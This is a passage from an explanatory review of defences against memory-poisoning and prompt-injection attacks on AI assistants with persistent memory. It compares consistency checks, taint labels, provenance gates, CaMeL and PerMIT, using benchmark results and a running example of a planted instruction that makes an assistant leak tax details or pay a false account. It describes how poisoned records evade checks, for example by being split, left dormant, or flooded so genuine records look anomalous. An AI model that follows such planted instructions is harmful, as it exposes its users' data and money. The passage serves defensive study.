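| Less weight for unreliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Consistency check, filter and source weighting together | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

Checks on memory writes work best when the harm is visible in the record itself. A rule about the month-end report could be a normal office instruction, and a check that rejected all such rules would make the memory much less useful.

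Gao and colleagues present the three kinds of record as steps of increasing difficulty, but dormant records also had the highest success rate before the consistency check. Relative to those initial rates, the check removed 89% of the successes with single records, 64% with dormant ones and 56% with split ones, so split records were the hardest to stop by this measure.

To test whether the planted records had caused the harm, the researchers removed them from the retrieved set and ran the same request again. The answer returned to normal in 89% to 96% of the cases where it had been wrong, depending on the kind of record. The consistency check lowered accuracy on tasks without hostile memories only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.7%. But the cases were fixed in advance, so the results don't show how well the check would work against an attacker who had practised on it.

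### On retrieval

By the time Dana asks about tax, the email may be weeks old. Her request is harmless, and her assistant may not read anything new from a stranger while answering it. Li and colleagues point out that defences which inspect only what arrives during each request can therefore miss a sleeper attack. In slightly simplified form, the assistant's next action in that later interaction depends on three things:

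$$a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, s, g).$$

Here, $x$ is Dana's request, $s$ is the stored state, and $g$ contains the actions and tool results so far. The hostile text is in $s$, which such a check never examines.

Whether a defence checks a recalled memory depends on how the software returns it to the model. Das and colleagues note that recalled records often enter the system instructions, where defences built for tool results don't check them. A model trained to rank those instructions above other text may then be more likely to follow the payload. OpenClaw searches its memory with a tool, so a check on every tool result would cover the record, though the record may no longer show where it came from.

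A-MemGuard checks at this point by comparing the lines of reasoning that related memories lead to and treating one that disagrees with the rest as suspect. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, tested it against the Trojan Hippo attack on four models. With a retrieval store, the defence reduced the attack's success rate on Kimi K2.5 only from 80% to 70%. The rate rose from 20% to 25% on GPT-5.4 and from 10% to 15% on GLM-5, changes small enough to be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never leaked, with or without the defence. Jiang and colleagues were comparing A-MemGuard with their own system, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

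A consensus check needs other memories on the same subject. If Dana's assistant has only one record about how to handle tax questions, no other record can contradict it. An attacker can also plant many copies of a hostile record. In the *Zombie Agents* test, almost half the records the system fetched were hostile, so a comparison might have treated the genuine ones as the exceptions.

Attacks split across several records are easier to disrupt at retrieval, because they need several of those records at once. In the MemPoison benchmark, giving less weight to unreliable sources cut the success rate of split records by two-thirds but had little effect on the other kinds. Das and colleagues tried to break up single payloads by limiting each stored record to 80 characters. With an explicit list, this had no effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the attack still succeeded 85% of the time. The automated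 search had found payloads that worked within the limit.

Adding checks helps less if they catch the same attacks. If the three defences in the last row of the MemPoison table failed independently, split records would succeed about 3% of the time, but the measured rate was 11.6%.

### Before an action

A defence can make its last check after the assistant requests to send Dana's details and before the application carries out the request. MELON, a defence that Wen and colleagues describe, tests what caused such a request by running the agent again with the user's message masked. If the agent still makes a similar tool call, the call probably came from text in the tool results and not from the user.

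This suits an injection that takes effect whatever the user asked. But masking Dana's message would also hide the subject that triggers the stored instruction about tax, so the suspicious call might disappear from the second run and look legitimate. With the false account number, Dana's request is the reason for the payment, and only the number is wrong.

Other defences track where information came from and limit what it may influence, regardless of what the model does. Das and colleagues tested a simple policy with two labels, tainted and untainted.

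1. A session starts untainted. It becomes tainted when the assistant opens the inbox or retrieves a tainted record, and stays so until it ends.
2. Anything the system saves during a tainted session carries the tainted label.
3. During a tainted session, the software blocks every tool that can send data out.

They prove that the Trojan Hippo attack can't succeed under these rules. The instruction works only if it is in the context when Dana asks about tax. The system saved it after the assistant had opened the inbox, so the record is tainted. Retrieving it taints the new session, so the software blocks the email to the attacker.

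The proof doesn't depend on how the model behaves, but it assumes that the labels follow the content everywhere. It excludes cases where an agent moves hostile content into an untainted record, or where data leaks through the arguments of another tool. It also covers only theft, so a false medical history could still mislead Dana in a session where the assistant sends nothing.

Das and colleagues measured an attack success rate of zero, which is consistent with the proof. Jiang and colleagues recorded 10% for the same policy on GLM-5, with both an explicit list and Mem0. If the proof is valid, either the software in the second test didn't meet one of the proof's assumptions, or the test counted events as successes that the proof doesn't cover.

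The provenance gate designed by Maloyan and Namiot keeps a list of sources instead of a single label. Let $\Pi_\alpha$ be the set of sources behind a proposed action $\alpha$, and $\mathcal{T}$ the sources that the owner trusts. Leaving out some technical conditions, the rule is

$$\text{allow } \alpha \iff \Pi_\alpha \subseteq \mathcal{T} \ \text{ or the owner has approved exactly } \alpha.$$

The model's output carries the source labels of everything in its context, so an agent can't remove the label from a stranger's text by rewording it. The owner approves actions through a separate device that the model can't control, and each approval works once. In the scheduled "health check" attack, the gate would stop the job because the attacker's web address came from a stranger's email.

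A warning in the context does not reliably stop the attack. Maloyan and Namiot gave a model a planted note together with OpenClaw's own security warning, and the model still created the attacker's job in 19 of 20 trials.

Their gate also has a proof, which rests on seven assumptions. One is that every read and write passes through a point where the software can label or check it. Their working code covers five of the ten points, and they haven't yet measured how many attacks it stops or how many ordinary tasks it interrupts. It could interrupt them often, because $\Pi_\alpha$ includes the source of everything that has been in the context since the session began. After reading one stranger's email, Dana's assistant would need her approval for every later message or purchase in that session.

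CaMeL, an earlier system, uses one model to plan the work and call tools, and a second model, without tools, to handle untrusted content. The second model can pass back only structured results that satisfy a policy. PerMIT, by Jiang and colleagues, applies similar ideas to memories that last across sessions.

In PerMIT, the main model receives only a reference to each stored outside record, not its text. A separate reader with no tools searches the records. Before a value from a record can reach a sensitive tool, a confirmation gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. A person or another language model then accepts or rejects the value. Jiang and colleagues prove that no outside value reaches a sensitive tool without this confirmation, and checked the core of the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

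PerMIT's approvals last longer than the provenance gate's. Once Dana confirms a value for a tool, the assistant can use it with that tool again for any purpose without asking. This saves her time, but if she confirmed an outside address so the assistant could send a menu there, the same confirmation would let it send her tax details there later.

### Guarantees and the tasks they prevent

Dana first asked the assistant to find the restaurant's quote and send Tom the price. Under the two-label policy, the assistant could find the quote but not send the message, because it had opened the inbox. Das and colleagues measured such losses on seven types of ordinary task. The table gives the range of attack success across the kinds of memory each defence applies to. The researchers refined the hostile emails separately against each defence.

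| Defence | Attack success, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Attack success, GPT-5-mini | Ordinary tasks that suffered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80–100% | 15–85% | – |
| Save only the user's words | 5–10% | 0% | Recalling the assistant's earlier suggestions |
| Save nothing after opening the inbox | 0–5% | 0% | Recalling facts from a session that used the inbox, or replying with them |
| Limit records to 80 characters | 20–85% | 0–15% | Various, depending on the kind of memory |
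| Block sending after untrusted text | 0% | 0% | Replying to email |

In 23 of the 28 combinations of defence, memory and model, the attack succeeded at most 5% of the time. Four of the five exceptions involved the character limit.

An average completion rate can obscure the fact that a defence makes some types of task impossible. With Gemini and a retrieval store, the assistant completed 99% of ordinary tasks when it had no defence. Banning it from saving after it opened the inbox reduced this to 71%, as did banning it from sending. Each ban left five of the seven types of task largely intact and made the other two impossible. The researchers therefore also report a harmonic mean, which is zero for both bans because it falls to zero if any type of task fails completely.

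The results for the ban on sending are better than its rules seem to allow. The paper lists two types of task that the ban stopped, both of which involve replying to email. A third type also requires the assistant to read the inbox and send a reply, using facts from an earlier session. If all three types had failed, the average could have been at most 57%.

Saving only the user's words had a narrower effect. With a retrieval store, Gemini's success at recalling the assistant's own suggestions fell from 95% to 25%, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 100% to zero. With Mem0, the same defence made Gemini 42 percentage points better at two types of email task, because the memory contained less clutter.

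The best defence depended on how people would use the assistant. Das and colleagues found that a ban on saving after opening the inbox gave the best balance for users who mainly want the assistant to remember things, and that saving only the user's words gave the best balance for those who mainly handle email. Both results were for a retrieval store, and the usage patterns were invented because no public data on them exists.

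Flexible systems such as CaMeL and PerMIT are designed to let agents do more tasks, with varying success. Jiang and colleagues cite automated tests on the AgentDyn benchmark in which CaMeL completed no tasks. AgentDyn's tasks are dynamic, so a plan made in advance may not fit them.

PerMIT did much better in its designers' own tests. When the gate always made the right decision, the assistant completed 89% to 97% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. When a small language model, Qwen 3.5 4B, made the decisions, the range was 71% to 84%. Under the ban on sending, tested in the same study, the assistant completed 25% to 67%, depending on the model and the kind of memory. The study didn't test the gate separately from PerMIT's more capable memory reader, so some of PerMIT's advantage may come from the reader.

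No attack succeeded against PerMIT with any of the three language-model verifiers. But attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time even when the researchers set the gate to accept everything, so the verifiers had few successful attacks left to stop. The researchers also did not search for payloads that could deceive the verifiers, which they list as an open question.

Frequent confirmations also take work, and people may stop reading them. PerMIT can reduce the number by letting users share approved records. After enough separate users have confirmed a record, others can use it without confirming it themselves. In a simulated community of 120 users, this cut approvals by an average of 2.36 per user, or 38%.

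Jiang and colleagues calculate that a hostile record would have less than a 0.9% chance per attempt of gaining shared approval, given the accuracy they assume for reviewers. The risk rises if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, as copies of one model might. In a live test, none of 12 hostile records gained approval, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%.

Even a gate with a proof can let the false account number through. When Dana asks her assistant to pay the deposit, PerMIT would show her the number and the email it came from. If the sender looks like the restaurant and she doesn't know the real number, she may well confirm it. The payment would then satisfy the theorem, which guarantees that someone approved the value but not that the value is correct.
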